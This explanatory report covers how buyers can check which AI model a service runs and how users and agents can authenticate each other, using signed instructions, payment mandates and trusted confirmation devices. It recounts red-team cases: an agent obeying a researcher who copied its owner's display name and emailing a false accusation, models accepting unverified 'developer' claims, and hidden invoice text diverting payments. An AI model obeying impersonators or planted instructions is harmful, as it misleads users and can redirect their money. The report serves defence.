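Here P is the probability of each possible answer. The difference from the advertised model is *π* × [P(substitute) − P(advertised)], so replacing a tenth of the answers produces only a tenth of the difference that replacing all of them would. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) presents a test for this situation. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers replaced, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model. The test also requires a copy of the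 advertised model's weights, so customers can't use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude.

Compressed versions of the same model can be even harder to spot. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell full models' answers from those of versions that store the weights less precisely, and the programs did no better than guessing.

A seller might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. Fang and colleagues make their questions look ordinary and can generate new ones, but they acknowledge that their method offers no cryptographic security against a relay that recognises the questions perfectly.

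Miao and colleagues found that legitimate changes to the settings or hidden instructions could make the genuine model fail an identity test. A test may also pass a model that performs much worse than the customer expected. Three sellers' "Gemini 2.5 Flash" passed the identity test used by Zhang and colleagues but answered only about 37 percent of medical questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for the official service. The researchers suspect that the sellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

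*AEX* (2026) explains that fingerprints can only suggest which model a service uses, while attestation identifies the software and environment. Apple's system makes this check before the device sends a request, so the result applies to the server that will handle it. An audit covers a sample of past answers and can't show what the seller will do with the next one. Audits also need something genuine for comparison. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), customers can compare a relay with the official service, but for a closed model they can compare the official service only with its own earlier answers.

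A provider could sign each answer together with the model's name. Customers could then detect a relay that altered the answer, but not a provider that signed a false model name. A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer would remove the need to trust either the provider or a chip maker. One system, zkLLM, can produce such proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but each proof takes up to 15 minutes. That is far too long for an agent that may call its model dozens of times to pay one invoice.

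## How can the agent know that the instruction comes from its user?

An agent can reliably tell its user from a stranger only if software outside the AI model checks who sent each message. The name and tone of a message don't prove who sent it, because anyone can copy them. For payments and other risky actions, the user should also approve the exact action on a screen that the agent can't alter.

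### Why the channel needs checks in both directions

If the agent obeyed anyone who sounded like the user, a thief could skip the fake panel and write to the agent directly, even if the user could always recognise the genuine agent.

A valid login shows that the user started a session, but not that they wrote a particular message or that nobody changed it on the way. If the user can't recognise the real agent, a fake agent panel could take the instruction "Pay the plumber 480 euros", change the account number to a thief's and pass it on through the user's logged-in browser. The agent would then pay the thief, even if it had checked the login perfectly.

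### A false owner in a new channel

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that ran on OpenClaw. In the first chapter's Discord test, an agent called Ash refused a researcher's requests for information about other users. The researcher then changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the impersonation because a Discord account's user ID stays the same when its display name changes.

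In the new private channel, Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own warnings about this person. It accepted the impostor's display name and tone as evidence of ownership and obeyed. In a later test, a researcher used the same trick to make Ash email its entire contact list an invented accusation against someone.

The case shows that an agent can make the right check in one conversation and skip it in the next. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so we can't infer from this one success how often such attacks work.

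*Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's user ID into the agent's permanent instructions. That would help, but the model would still have to compare the sender's ID with the owner's, and the agents in the paper could rewrite their own instructions. It would be safer for an ordinary program to check each sender's ID against a list that the agent can't edit, before the message reaches the model.

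### Why the model can't work it out from the text

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes how a model can correctly say that it can't verify someone's claim to be its developer, then treat the claim as verified later in the same conversation, even though the only new evidence is more text. Of the four hosted assistants in the study, ChatGPT declined to declare the claim verified. The study concerns what models accept in conversation and did not demonstrate a break-in to a protected system.

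A better model might make this mistake less often, but there is a limit to what any model can learn from text alone. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, proved this for checkers that can't see who wrote the text they read. Let *p*(genuine) be the probability that the checker allows an action when a legitimate source wrote the text, and *p*(forged) the probability when an attacker wrote it. Then:

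*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ *D*

Here *D* measures how different the two kinds of text are. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker imitates the genuine text perfectly, *D* is 0 and the checker is as likely to allow a forgery as a genuine request.

Agent software can also mislabel who wrote a piece of text. When a conversation grows too long, the software has a model summarise the earlier part. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and the software filed every one as a message from the user. Words from a web page could therefore reappear as if the user had typed them.

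The proposed remedy is to authenticate each user message when it arrives and keep an exact copy. The agent still works from the summary, but the program that authorizes its actions reads only the authenticated messages. In 40 simulated attacks on this design, none of the attacker's actions went through. An attacker who tampers with the records can still make the program block every action, which is a nuisance but much less dangerous than a forged payment.

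### Accounts, pairing and keys

Software can attach a user's identity to a message in several ways:

| Method | What the software checks | What an imposter would need |
|---|---|---|
| Account binding | The permanent ID of the sender's account | Access to the user's account |
| Pairing | Whether the user has approved this account or device | A paired device, or the user's mistaken approval |
| Signed instruction | Whether the user's key signed this exact instruction | The key, or a way to make the user sign the wrong thing |

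Account binding is the easiest to add because chat services already give each account an ID. But anyone who steals the login or picks up the user's unlocked phone can command the agent. An agent that also takes instructions by email needs a separate check for email.

Pairing can go further than the OpenClaw procedure described earlier and give the user's device a secret key for authenticating each later message. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that uses such keys, which users receive at enrolment by a route separate from the chat:

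1. The user's device combines the key with the user's ID, the session's ID, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time to produce a short code.
2. The gateway runs on a computer the agent doesn't control and has its own copy of the key. It rejects the message if the code is wrong, the nonce is not new or the time is outside a set window, normally 300 seconds.
3. Whenever the agent wants to use a tool through the gateway, it must cite the user's latest verified message. The gateway then checks whether that user may take the action.

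A stranger can still write "I am the owner", but the claim gives them no extra rights because the gateway goes by the key.

Kodathala tested 15 AI models on eight attacks based on *Agents of Chaos*. The models that completed the test refused between 38 and 100 percent of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded. This is partly to be expected, since Kodathala designed the gateway with the same incidents in mind. In a separate banking test, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that attackers had induced, but also one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

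The gateway can't help if the agent has tools that bypass it. Its identity check also doesn't stop prompt injection during a genuine request, because the agent is then using the real user's authority. Only the limits on what that user may do still apply.

Because the gateway and the user share a key, anyone who broke into the gateway could forge the user's instructions. A digital signature avoids this because the agent's side needs only the public key. The user's device could sign every chat message automatically, but this would show only which device sent the message, not who was using the device. Requiring a fingerprint for each message would be more secure but tiresome, so it makes sense to require one only for payments, deletions and new permissions.

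### Signing "pay 40 euros to A"

This example uses small numbers to show how RSA, a common signature method, protects an instruction. Suppose the user's device turns each payment into a number by adding the amount to the payee's place in the alphabet, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. "Pay 40 euros to A" gives 41, which leaves a remainder of 8. "Pay 400 euros to B" gives 402, which leaves a remainder of 6.

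1. The private key is 7. The device raises 8 to the 7th power, which is 2,097,152, and divides by 33. The remainder, 2, is the signature.
2. The public key is 3. The bank raises the signature to the 3rd power and gets 8. This matches the number for "pay 40 euros to A", so the bank accepts the payment.
3. An attacker changes the instruction to "pay 400 euros to B" but keeps the signature. The bank again gets 8 from the signature, but the new payment gives 6, so the bank refuses.

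With numbers this small, an attacker could work out the private key or find another payment that gives 8, such as 73 euros to A. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same hash. The signed message also needs a nonce and an expiry time, or someone could submit "pay 40 euros to A" twice.

Agents often reword an instruction or pass parts of it to other agents, and the user's signature won't match the new text. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes signing each new version, linking it to the previous one, and preventing any version from gaining permissions that earlier ones lacked. The agent signs these versions with its own key, so the user's authority must be established in the first instruction. *CONTINUITY* (2026) points out that a valid signature also doesn't show that the signer had permission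 to act, or that the approval is still current and hasn't already been used.

### Confirmation codes that fit only one payment

European payment rules already tie a customer's approval to a particular payment, a requirement known as dynamic linking. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the payment provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the confirmation code is valid only for that amount and payee. The provider may accept each code only once and must protect the displayed details from tampering throughout the process.

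Unlike an ordinary login code, a linked code is tied to the payment the customer agreed to, so a thief who captured it couldn't use it for any other payment.

The rules don't prescribe a technology. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions that the codes could be based on one-time passwords or digital signatures. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, adds that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code. So the bank's server can create the link itself.

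Providers may skip the confirmation for online payments of up to 30 euros, within limits on their total or number, and for payments to payees on a list the customer has approved. An agent that makes many small purchases could therefore make some of them without a fresh confirmation. The rules cover only payments, but an agent could apply the same principle before deleting files or sending an email.

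### How the Agent Payments Protocol records consent

Dynamic linking works best when the user is there to approve a payment, but people may also want an agent to buy something while they are away. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google contributed to the FIDO Alliance, covers both situations with signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the user authorised the agent to buy. A payment mandate shows the companies that handle the money whom to pay, how much and by which payment method.

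AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a purchase with the user present:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the details of the purchase.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", an interface that displays them to the user.
3. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them with the user's key. Both mandates contain a hash of the shop's signed details, which ties them to that purchase.
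4. The company that supplies the payment credentials checks the payment mandate, and the shop checks the checkout mandate against the cart. The payment then goes ahead.

If the user will be away, they sign "open" mandates that set limits. In the documentation's example, the agent may spend up to $200 on a particular pair of sneakers at one shop, within an hour. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds the sneakers for $199, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase, and the shop and payment companies check them against the user's limits.

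AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker and forbids running the trusted surface with a language model. It also has a rule against agents using the same open mandate for several purchases. Since a dishonest agent could ignore that rule, payment companies should keep their own record of used mandates.

AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign with its own key instead of the user's. The mandate then shows only that the provider vouches for the user's consent, which would be weak evidence in a dispute with that provider.

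Mandates would do little good if an attacker could leave them out. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a wider set of rules for online shopping by agents, requires a shop to refuse any purchase without a mandate once the shop and the agent platform have both declared support for mandates. Shops that haven't adopted the system don't have this protection.

The standards are unfinished. The FIDO Alliance is still developing AP2. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has asked for comments on a draft framework for purchases by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework is meant to let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorised.

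### Did the user see what they signed?

A passkey can sign a payment as well as a login if the service builds the payment details into the challenge. But *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that the device signs the challenge without displaying it, so the user sees only what the page shows. A dishonest page could display "Pay 40 euros to A" while the challenge contained "Pay 400 euros to B". The user's fingerprint and the signature would both be genuine, but they wouldn't prove that the user had seen the larger payment.

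Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects the user only if someone who has taken over the agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that follows. Replying "yes" in the agent's own chat fails the first condition because the agent controls that chat. A one-time code that isn't linked to the payment fails the second.

In trusted rendering, the agent submits the payee, account and amount, and a program it can't alter uses them to compose the card the user reads. After the user approves, that program carries out the stored request and accepts no changes from the agent. If hidden text in the plumber's invoice had made the agent substitute a thief's account, the card would show the thief's account number, however the agent described the payment. The user would still have to notice that the number was wrong.

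Kodathala and colleagues tested such cards with 15 language models acting as approvers. Each model judged 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests. The models refused 30 percent of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description. With a card composed by trusted code, they refused 98 percent, and every model improved.

The models also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests when they saw the card, but none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals were a side effect of the test, which used placeholders instead of real message text. The models cited the placeholders in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2 percent.

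No people took part, so the results don't show how many users would catch a wrong account number. The earlier experiments with warnings suggest that people may read less carefully than the models did. A card helps only if other software can't draw over it, which is hard to guarantee on a compromised computer (see the next chapter).

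## What if the user's own computer cannot be trusted?

If an attacker controls the user's computer, the user needs a separate trusted object to communicate securely with a distant server. A printed sheet of codes is enough for sending a choice from a fixed list. To approve an agent's payments, the user needs a device with a screen or keypad that the attacker can't control, and many popular security products have neither. Even a good device fails if people can't understand what it displays. This problem helped thieves rob the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025.

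### A human, a server and a dishonest computer

Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, worked out exactly when a person can communicate securely through a computer that an attacker controls. Their model has four parties:

- The human is honest and can read, write, compare messages and make up random values, but can't do cryptography unaided.
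- The computer is dishonest. The attacker sees everything the human types and decides everything that appears on the screen.
- The server is honest and can do any computation.
- The trusted device is also honest. It may be a card reader with its own keypad or just a sheet of paper.

The parties communicate over four kinds of channels. On an insecure channel, the attacker can read and change messages. On an authentic channel, the attacker can read messages but can't alter or forge them. On a confidential channel, the attacker can't read messages but can insert new ones. A secure channel is both authentic and confidential.

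Basin and colleagues studied which channels must exist for a user to communicate securely with a server when the user's computer cannot be trusted. In their model, the user has no direct link to the server. Every channel to or from the computer is insecure, while any channel between the user and a separate device, or between that device and the server, is secure. They proved by hand that some combinations of channels make secure communication impossible, and used Tamarin, an automatic proof tool, to check a working procedure for each of the others.

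### Why the computer alone is not enough

If the human has no trusted device and shares no secret with the server, an attacker who controls the human's computer can impersonate either one to the other. Everything the human sends or receives passes through that computer, so the attacker can write a program that sends the server the same kinds of messages the human would, and the server can't tell the difference. Encryption doesn't help, because the human would have to rely on the compromised computer to do it.

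A password is a shared secret, but a compromised computer can record it as the user types and then attach it to any instruction. Boldyreva, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Human Computing for Handling Strong Corruptions in Authenticated Key Exchange*, designed logins that limit the damage. After someone logs in from a compromised machine, their past and future sessions on uncompromised machines remain secure, but the attacker still controls the session on the compromised one.

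### Voting through a dishonest computer

Basin and colleagues use code voting to show how little a trusted device needs to do. Before an election, the authority gives each voter a sheet with a random code beside each candidate's name. Every voter's sheet is different, and it arrives by a route that doesn't involve the voter's computer. For example, one sheet might list 4719 for Adams and 8306 for Baker.

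1. The voter wants Baker, finds 8306 on the sheet and types it into the computer.
2. The computer sends 8306 to the election server.
3. The server looks up this voter's sheet and records a vote for Baker.

The computer has the code 8306 but no record of which candidate it stands for. To switch the vote to Adams, it would have to guess Adams's code, 4719, and with random four-digit codes a single guess would have a 1 in 9,999 chance of being right. The computer could still block the vote. If the sheet also listed a secret reply code for each candidate, the server could send back the one for the chosen candidate, and the voter would know that the right vote had arrived.

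The same idea works for messages from the server. A patient could write a made-up code word beside each possible result on a paper form and post the form to a laboratory with a sample. The laboratory would later send only the code word for the actual result. The patient's computer could not interpret that word or replace it with another valid one.

Codes work only for messages listed in advance. In theory a person could spell out any message with enough codes, but Basin and colleagues consider this unrealistic outside isolated military uses.

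### What each direction requires

The table gives the conditions for a secure channel when the human starts with no secrets. A message can reach its destination by passing through the dishonest computer, for example in encrypted form.

| Direction | For any message | For a choice from a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Human to server | The human can enter the message into the device, and the device can reach the server | The same, or the human can read the device and reach the server |
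| Server to human | The server can reach the device, and the human can read the device | The human can read the device and the server can reach the human, or the human can write to the device and a loop of channels connects the server, the device and the human |

To keep a new message secret, the human has to enter it into the trusted device, because anything typed into the computer is no longer secret. Authenticity alone is easier to achieve. Messages must be able to get from sender to recipient, the human and the device must have a channel in at least one direction, and the device must be able to both receive and send. A printed code sheet can't receive anything, but a small gadget with a screen can meet these conditions:

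1. The user types "Pay 40 euros to A" into the computer, which passes it to the gadget.
2. The gadget displays the payment with a code, which it computes from the payment and a key it shares with the server.
3. The user checks the payment and types the code into the computer.
4. The computer sends the payment and the code to the server, which repeats the calculation.

If the computer changes the payment before step 2, the gadget displays the changed version. If it changes the payment later, the code no longer matches. The attacker can read the payment throughout but can't alter it without giving the user or the server a chance to notice.

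### An agent behind a compromised laptop

If an agent runs on its provider's servers, the provider is the server in this model, a malware-infected laptop is the dishonest computer, and the trusted device might be a phone.

To hide a whole conversation from the laptop, the user would have to type every instruction and read every answer on the phone, and might as well use the agent's phone app. It is more practical to protect important actions from tampering. The user could chat on the laptop, accepting that an attacker may be reading, and approve payments on the phone, where malware on the laptop couldn't hide a changed account number.

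The laptop could still display "Paid" when the agent had paid nothing, so the phone should show results as well as requests. The phone also wouldn't protect the user from false advice, such as the altered installation command in SquareX's demonstration, if the user followed it without checking it on the phone.

A code sheet could list codes for a few fixed commands to the agent, such as "stop all tasks". A code for "approve" would be dangerous because it wouldn't identify what the user was approving. The laptop could show the user one payment and use the code to approve another.

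### When the agent runs on the laptop itself

Some agents, including those set up with OpenClaw, can run on the user's own computer. An attacker who controls that computer can change the agent's program, memory and instructions, so even a perfectly protected message would reach a compromised agent. The AI model may run on a distant server, but software on the user's computer controls what is sent to the model and what is done with its answers.

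If the user's computer can't be trusted, the honest server has to be the service that carries out the action, such as the bank. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent and the laptop as a single adversary and asks how the bank can know that a human approved a payment. A permission prompt on the laptop is weak evidence of approval, because an agent that can run commands could start a program in advance to answer it. Files on the laptop are harder to protect, since no outside service controls access to them. The user would first have to give that control to a program that the agent can't reach.

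### What a trusted device must be able to do

Basin and colleagues assumed secure channels to the device and allowed it to share a key with the server in advance. Breckenridge and colleagues dropped both assumptions. They required that the service accept an honest user's approval, and that it never accept an approval for an action unless the user saw a request for that action and agreed. They proved that this is possible if and only if two conditions hold:

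- Between the user and the device, either the device can show the user something the attacker can't read, or the user can send the device something the attacker can't forge.
- Between the service and the device, either the service can send the device something the attacker can't read, or the device can send the service something the attacker can't forge.

An attacker can imitate the user to the device if the condition for the user fails, and the device to the service if the condition for the service fails.

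Even if users can type only on the laptop, they can confirm a payment using a separate device with a screen that the attacker can't read. The device displays the payment with a fresh random code, and the user types the code into the laptop. The laptop sends the payment and code back to the device, which signs the payment only if both match what it displayed. Malware on the laptop can't approve a payment alone because it doesn't have the code until the user types it.

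The service usually verifies the device through attestation, here a manufacturer's certificate showing that a genuine device generated the key. Without it, malware could register its own key during setup, and the service would mistake the malware for the device.

Breckenridge and colleagues also considered users who want to let the agent approve its own actions, perhaps to save effort or to blame the agent later. A device prevents this only if the user can't copy its key. The table gives the main results of the comparison.

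| Device | Works for an honest user | Stops a user from delegating approval | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a USB token with a screen | Yes | Yes | It displays the action and holds a key that nobody can copy |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | It can do the same |
| Ledger Nano X with a key derived from the recovery phrase | Yes | No | The user can copy the key into other software |
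| Phone running Countersign | Yes | Yes | The service can verify the app, and each approval needs a fingerprint or face scan |
| Phone running a push-approval app such as Duo Mobile | No | No | The service can't verify that a genuine app holds the key |
| Security key without a screen | No | No | The user can't see what it signs |
| Code from an authenticator app | No | No | The code isn't tied to an action |
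| Code sent by text message or email | No | No | An agent that can read the message can use the code |

A hardware wallet is a small device that stores the keys to someone's cryptocurrency. Existing Ledger apps don't do this, so the Ledger results describe what the hardware could support. Countersign is the researchers' own prototype, so they had a reason to look for what other products lacked. They also judge Duo strictly, counting only what the service can check for itself. A service that trusted Duo to check the keys, display requests faithfully and report results honestly could get the same protection on Android.

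A phone also has to be free of the attacker. Agents that operate phones often use accessibility features to read the screen and tap buttons. Countersign requires a fingerprint or face scan because software can't simulate one, but it relies on the phone's operating system to display the right payment. The service can check an Android phone's condition at each approval, though it would miss an attacker who took over the system after the phone started. On an iPhone, the service can't detect whether someone has removed the built-in restrictions.

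### Why a security key needs a screen

A security key without a screen, such as a YubiKey, has a button that software can't press and a private key that nobody can copy. The manufacturer can certify the device, so the service can verify that it is genuine. But the user relies on the laptop to show what the key is about to sign, so a compromised laptop can show one payment and have the key sign another, as a dishonest web page can with a passkey.

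Pressing the button on the key signals approval without showing which payment the user approved. A screen on the key would fix this by displaying the payment it was about to sign. A keypad would also work if the user typed in the payment. A key without a screen still works well against phishing sites because the user's own browser has not been compromised in those attacks.

### Why Google withdrew Android Protected Confirmation

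Google introduced Android Protected Confirmation in 2018 with Android 9 so that phones could display a message, such as a payment to approve, without relying on Android. Software in a protected area of the phone, separate from the operating system, displayed the message. Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* explains that even an attacker who had taken over Android's kernel was not meant to be able to change the message or fake the user's response. The user confirmed by pressing the power button twice, and the phone signed the message with a key reserved for such confirmations.

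Android Developers Blog (2018) listed partners that planned to use the feature, including Royal Bank of Canada, for transfers between people. Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, had shown in a test how a patient could use it to confirm a dose.

Google said it withdrew the feature because of cost and low demand, and didn't mention a security failure. The feature's developers explained, in OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, that manufacturers had to run a lot of device-specific display code in the protected area, which was expensive to maintain because they couldn't share one version. Few app developers adopted the feature because Android offered other ways to confirm a user's intent, which its developers acknowledged were less secure but more widely available. By 2023, Google's Pixel was the only brand that supported it, according to the Taiwanese article *Google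 居然默默砍了 Android 內建的安全交易保護機制,因為都沒其他人想採納* (2024). An app that required it would have excluded most Android users.

Agents may give phone makers a stronger reason to pay for such a screen, since many more kinds of apps would have a use for it. Breckenridge and colleagues urge phone makers to provide one.

### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit. Several people had to approve transfers from the wallet, and they signed with hardware devices. The thieves had tampered with the web interface of Safe, the service Bybit used to manage the wallet. The signers saw a routine transfer on their computer screens, but the interface sent their devices a different transaction, which gave the thieves control of the wallet.

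Under the model, the tampered interface counts as part of the dishonest computer, even though the attackers got in through the wallet service instead of infecting the signers' laptops. The hardware devices protected the keys, and every signature was genuine. Requiring several signers added little protection because they all relied on the same interface.

The devices had their own screens but didn't show the transaction in a form the signers could readily understand. Security engineers call this kind of approval blind signing. If a device shows only a hash, the user has to compare it with the hash of the intended transaction. People can't calculate that hash in their heads, and they can't trust the computer that could calculate it for them.

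The theft is consistent with both theorems, which assume that the device shows the human the actual message. The theft also explains why the Ledger results depend on a purpose-built app. An agent's device would have to display "Pay 480 euros to the plumber" with the account number, rather than the encoded request sent to the bank. Payments are fairly easy to display, but if an agent has to run a long program, a small screen can show the program's name but not everything it will do.

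### When a second device adds nothing

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether moving an approval to a phone helps. They compared their approval card on a phone with the same card displayed by trusted code on the computer running the agent. The results matched in 137 of 140 combinations of scripted attack and simulated user. They matched every time in AgentDojo, a public set of attacks on agents.

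The phone made no measurable difference because the simulated attackers took over the agent but never the computer's display, so the card on the computer was already trustworthy. The three exceptions came from an "allow similar" option that only the phone version offered. With a careless simulated user, this option raised the success rate of one attack from 30 to 70 percent, because one approval also covered later actions.

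If an agent is confined to a browser panel, a confirmation shown by the operating system may be enough. An agent that can run any command on the laptop might gain control of the display, in which case it becomes important to confirm on a separate device. It is still unknown whether people would read payment details more carefully on a phone.

### What if the user makes a mistake?

The theorems assume that users follow the procedure correctly. *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) instead models an "untrained" user, who may skip any step or obey any instruction from the attacker. It also models users who follow simple rules, such as comparing every message they receive with the one they meant to send. The table shows whether a server could be sure that a message came from the user when the user's computer was compromised.

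| How the user confirms | Perfect user | User who compares messages | Untrained user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses OK on the device | Secure | Not secure | Not secure |
| Copies a code shown with the message | Secure | Secure | Not secure |
| Types the message into the device | Secure | Secure | Secure |

If the user approves payments by pressing an OK button, an attacker can submit a payment and wait for the user to press the button without looking. The rule about comparing messages doesn't help, because it applies only to messages the user reads. Having to copy a code makes the user look at the screen, but they may still copy it without reading the payment. Similarly, some students using Bumpy copied two digits and missed the wrong web address beside them.

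Typing the message into the device gives the most protection because the device signs only what the user has entered. But it doesn't protect a user whom an attacker persuades to type in a thief's account number. Typing in every payment would also remove much of the convenience of having an agent, so a reasonable compromise might be to require it only for new payees and large amounts.

Comparing messages also requires the user to know the right details beforehand. Basin and colleagues assume that the user has them, for example on paper. But someone who asks an agent to find and pay a plumber's invoice may never have seen the account number. If they compare the number shown on their phone with the invoice on their laptop, malware on the laptop can alter the invoice to match. They need to get the number from a source the laptop can't change, such as a paper invoice or a call to the plumber.

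## What would an authenticated channel between a person and an agent require?

An authenticated channel would need seven protections. Most already exist separately, in login screens, passkeys, payment rules and hardware wallets. The specification below combines them. Nobody has built or tested the complete design, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on tests of the individual parts.

### Seven requirements

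The design depends on the initial setup, called enrolment. During enrolment, the user's device stores the agent's public key, and the agent's provider and the user's bank store public keys for the user's devices.

| Requirement | What it means | Failure that motivates it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention key | The user starts with a key press or gesture that no app can receive | 30 percent of people typed a real password into one fake Windows prompt |
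| Protected display | The operating system shows the agent where other software can't draw | A browser extension drew a copy of an agent's panel inside a web page |
| Fixed identity | Software checks that this is the agent the user enrolled | "Plus 5.6" was a stranger's chatbot at ChatGPT's real address |
| Signed instructions | The user's device signs each instruction | An agent obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's display name |
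| Trusted rendering | Trusted code composes the request from the actual action | Bybit's signers approved a transaction that differed from the one on their screens |
| Stop on failure | A failed check ends the exchange | 23 of 25 bank customers logged in although their picture was missing |
| Equal recovery | Regaining access takes as much proof as enrolling | SiteKey's exception for new computers let a fake site obtain the customer's picture |

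A fixed identity has to specify the individual agent as well as the provider's web address. A device that stored only "chatgpt.com" would accept any chatbot on that site, including Plus 5.6.

If the agent's key doesn't match, the device should show no text box, so the user has nowhere to type. But a provider's technical error would then lock out its real users.

### Paying a 4,200 euro invoice

Suppose a user receives an emailed invoice for 4,200 euros from a roofer they have never paid before. The user works on a laptop and has enrolled a phone for approving payments. The agent runs on its provider's servers.

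1. The user presses the attention key on the laptop. The operating system switches to a protected screen and sends the agent's server a nonce. The server signs the nonce together with details of the encrypted connection, so an imposter can't fetch the signature from the real agent and pass it on. The laptop checks the signature with the key it stored at enrolment. If the check succeeds, the screen shows the agent's name and a text box.
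2. The user attaches the invoice and types "Pay this invoice." The laptop signs the words, a hash of the invoice, a new nonce and the time. Ordinary software on the agent's server checks this signature before the model reads the message.
3. The agent reads the invoice and sends the bank the roofer's name, the account number and the amount. It has no key that can approve a payment, so the bank treats this only as a request.
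4. The bank adds a nonce and an expiry time, signs the request and sends it directly to the phone. The phone checks the bank's signature before it displays anything.
5. The phone shows the amount, the roofer's name and the words "new payee", and asks for the account number. The user copies the number from the roofer's paper estimate. If it matches the one in the request, the phone displays the full payment. The user approves with a fingerprint, and the phone signs exactly what it displayed.
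6. The bank checks the signature and the expiry time, confirms that the nonce is unused, and pays. It sends back a signed receipt, and the phone displays "Paid 4,200.00 euros".

If any of these checks fails, the exchange ends, and no button lets the user continue anyway.

The emerging payment standards contain several of these steps. UCP requires an agent platform to verify the shop's signature before presenting a purchase to the user, as the phone does in step 4. In AP2, the payment processor must return a signed receipt whether it accepts or rejects the request, and a hash ties the receipt to the user's approval. According to AP2's documentation, when the user is present, the shop can often communicate directly with the screen where the user approves. The agent then cannot alter the request on the way.

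### Five imposters against the payment

| Imposter | What stops the impersonation | What stops a diverted payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fake app | Fixed identity, unless the user enrolled the fake | Trusted rendering |
| Fake panel | Attention key and protected display, if the user presses the key | Trusted rendering |
| False account on the real site | Fixed identity, if the user presses the key | Trusted rendering |
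| False user | Signed instructions | Trusted rendering |
| Compromised laptop | None | Trusted rendering, because it happens on the phone |

Trusted rendering appears in every row because it doesn't depend on recognising the agent. The bank sends the request to the same phone no matter who asked for the payment, and a thief's account number won't match the one on the paper estimate.

This protects only payments that go through the bank's approval. A user who types into a fake panel without pressing the attention key still gives the imposter the invoice and anything else they attach. The imposter can also recommend a "new account number for the roofer". If the user types that number into the phone, it will match the thief's request and the payment will go through. None of the seven requirements stops a person from acting on false advice, which is what SquareX's fake sidebar relied on.

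An attacker who has compromised the laptop can imitate the protected screen and use the laptop's key to sign false instructions. A thief who picks up the unlocked laptop could also send instructions in the user's name, but neither could approve the payment without the phone.

### Enrolment and recovery

If the user enrols a fake, the fixed-identity check will accept the fake and reject the genuine agent from then on. Enrolment therefore needs evidence of the agent's identity from a source other than the app requesting enrolment.

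Pressing the attention key would be a safer way to reach an agent than following an advert or a download link. The operating system would then open its own list of agents with the verified names of their makers. No app could request to join the channel. The user might still pick the wrong name, but an imposter would first have to get onto the list.

A code that arrives by another route, such as the posted bank PIN described earlier, is stronger evidence. The device should stop if the code is missing, because many people in that test carried on when no PIN appeared.

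Official digital identities could also help. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that the FIDO Alliance and a project called WE BUILD see the EU's digital identity wallets as a foundation for trust in agents. A wallet mainly proves who the user is, so detecting a fake agent would also require the provider to have an official credential that the user's device could check.

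Recovery needs the same care, because a thief who can't forge the user's signature can claim to be the user and to have lost the phone. An emailed reset link would let the thief bypass all the other protections. It would be safer to require approval from another enrolled device or a printed code that the user stored at enrolment. Someone with neither would have to repeat the original identity check and then wait a few days, while the provider notified the old devices and the agent made no payments. This would be a real burden for honest users who had lost their only phone.

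Agents' keys change too. When a provider replaces its key, it can sign the new one with the old one, and users' devices can accept the change automatically. This works only while the old signature method is secure. If someone breaks that method before the provider replaces the key, the old key's signature no longer proves that the new key is genuine, and users have to enrol again.

### Many devices and several agents

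A user who reaches the same agent from a laptop, a phone, a speaker and a chat app needs a separate key for each device, so that losing one device doesn't mean replacing every key. The channels should also have different permissions, because otherwise an imposter would choose the weakest one. A chat app has no protected display, so a message there might start a task but should never approve a payment.

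Agents that pass work to other agents raise a different problem. AP2 ties an open mandate to one agent, and its current specification does not cover transferring that mandate to a second. The rule proposed for reworded instructions could apply here too, letting each handover reduce the budget, the time or the choice of shops but not add to them. The bank should also keep asking the user to confirm large payments on their own phone, however many agents the request has passed through. Handovers are likely to become more common. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are developing shared protocols so that their agents can communicate.

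### Voice-only and disabled users

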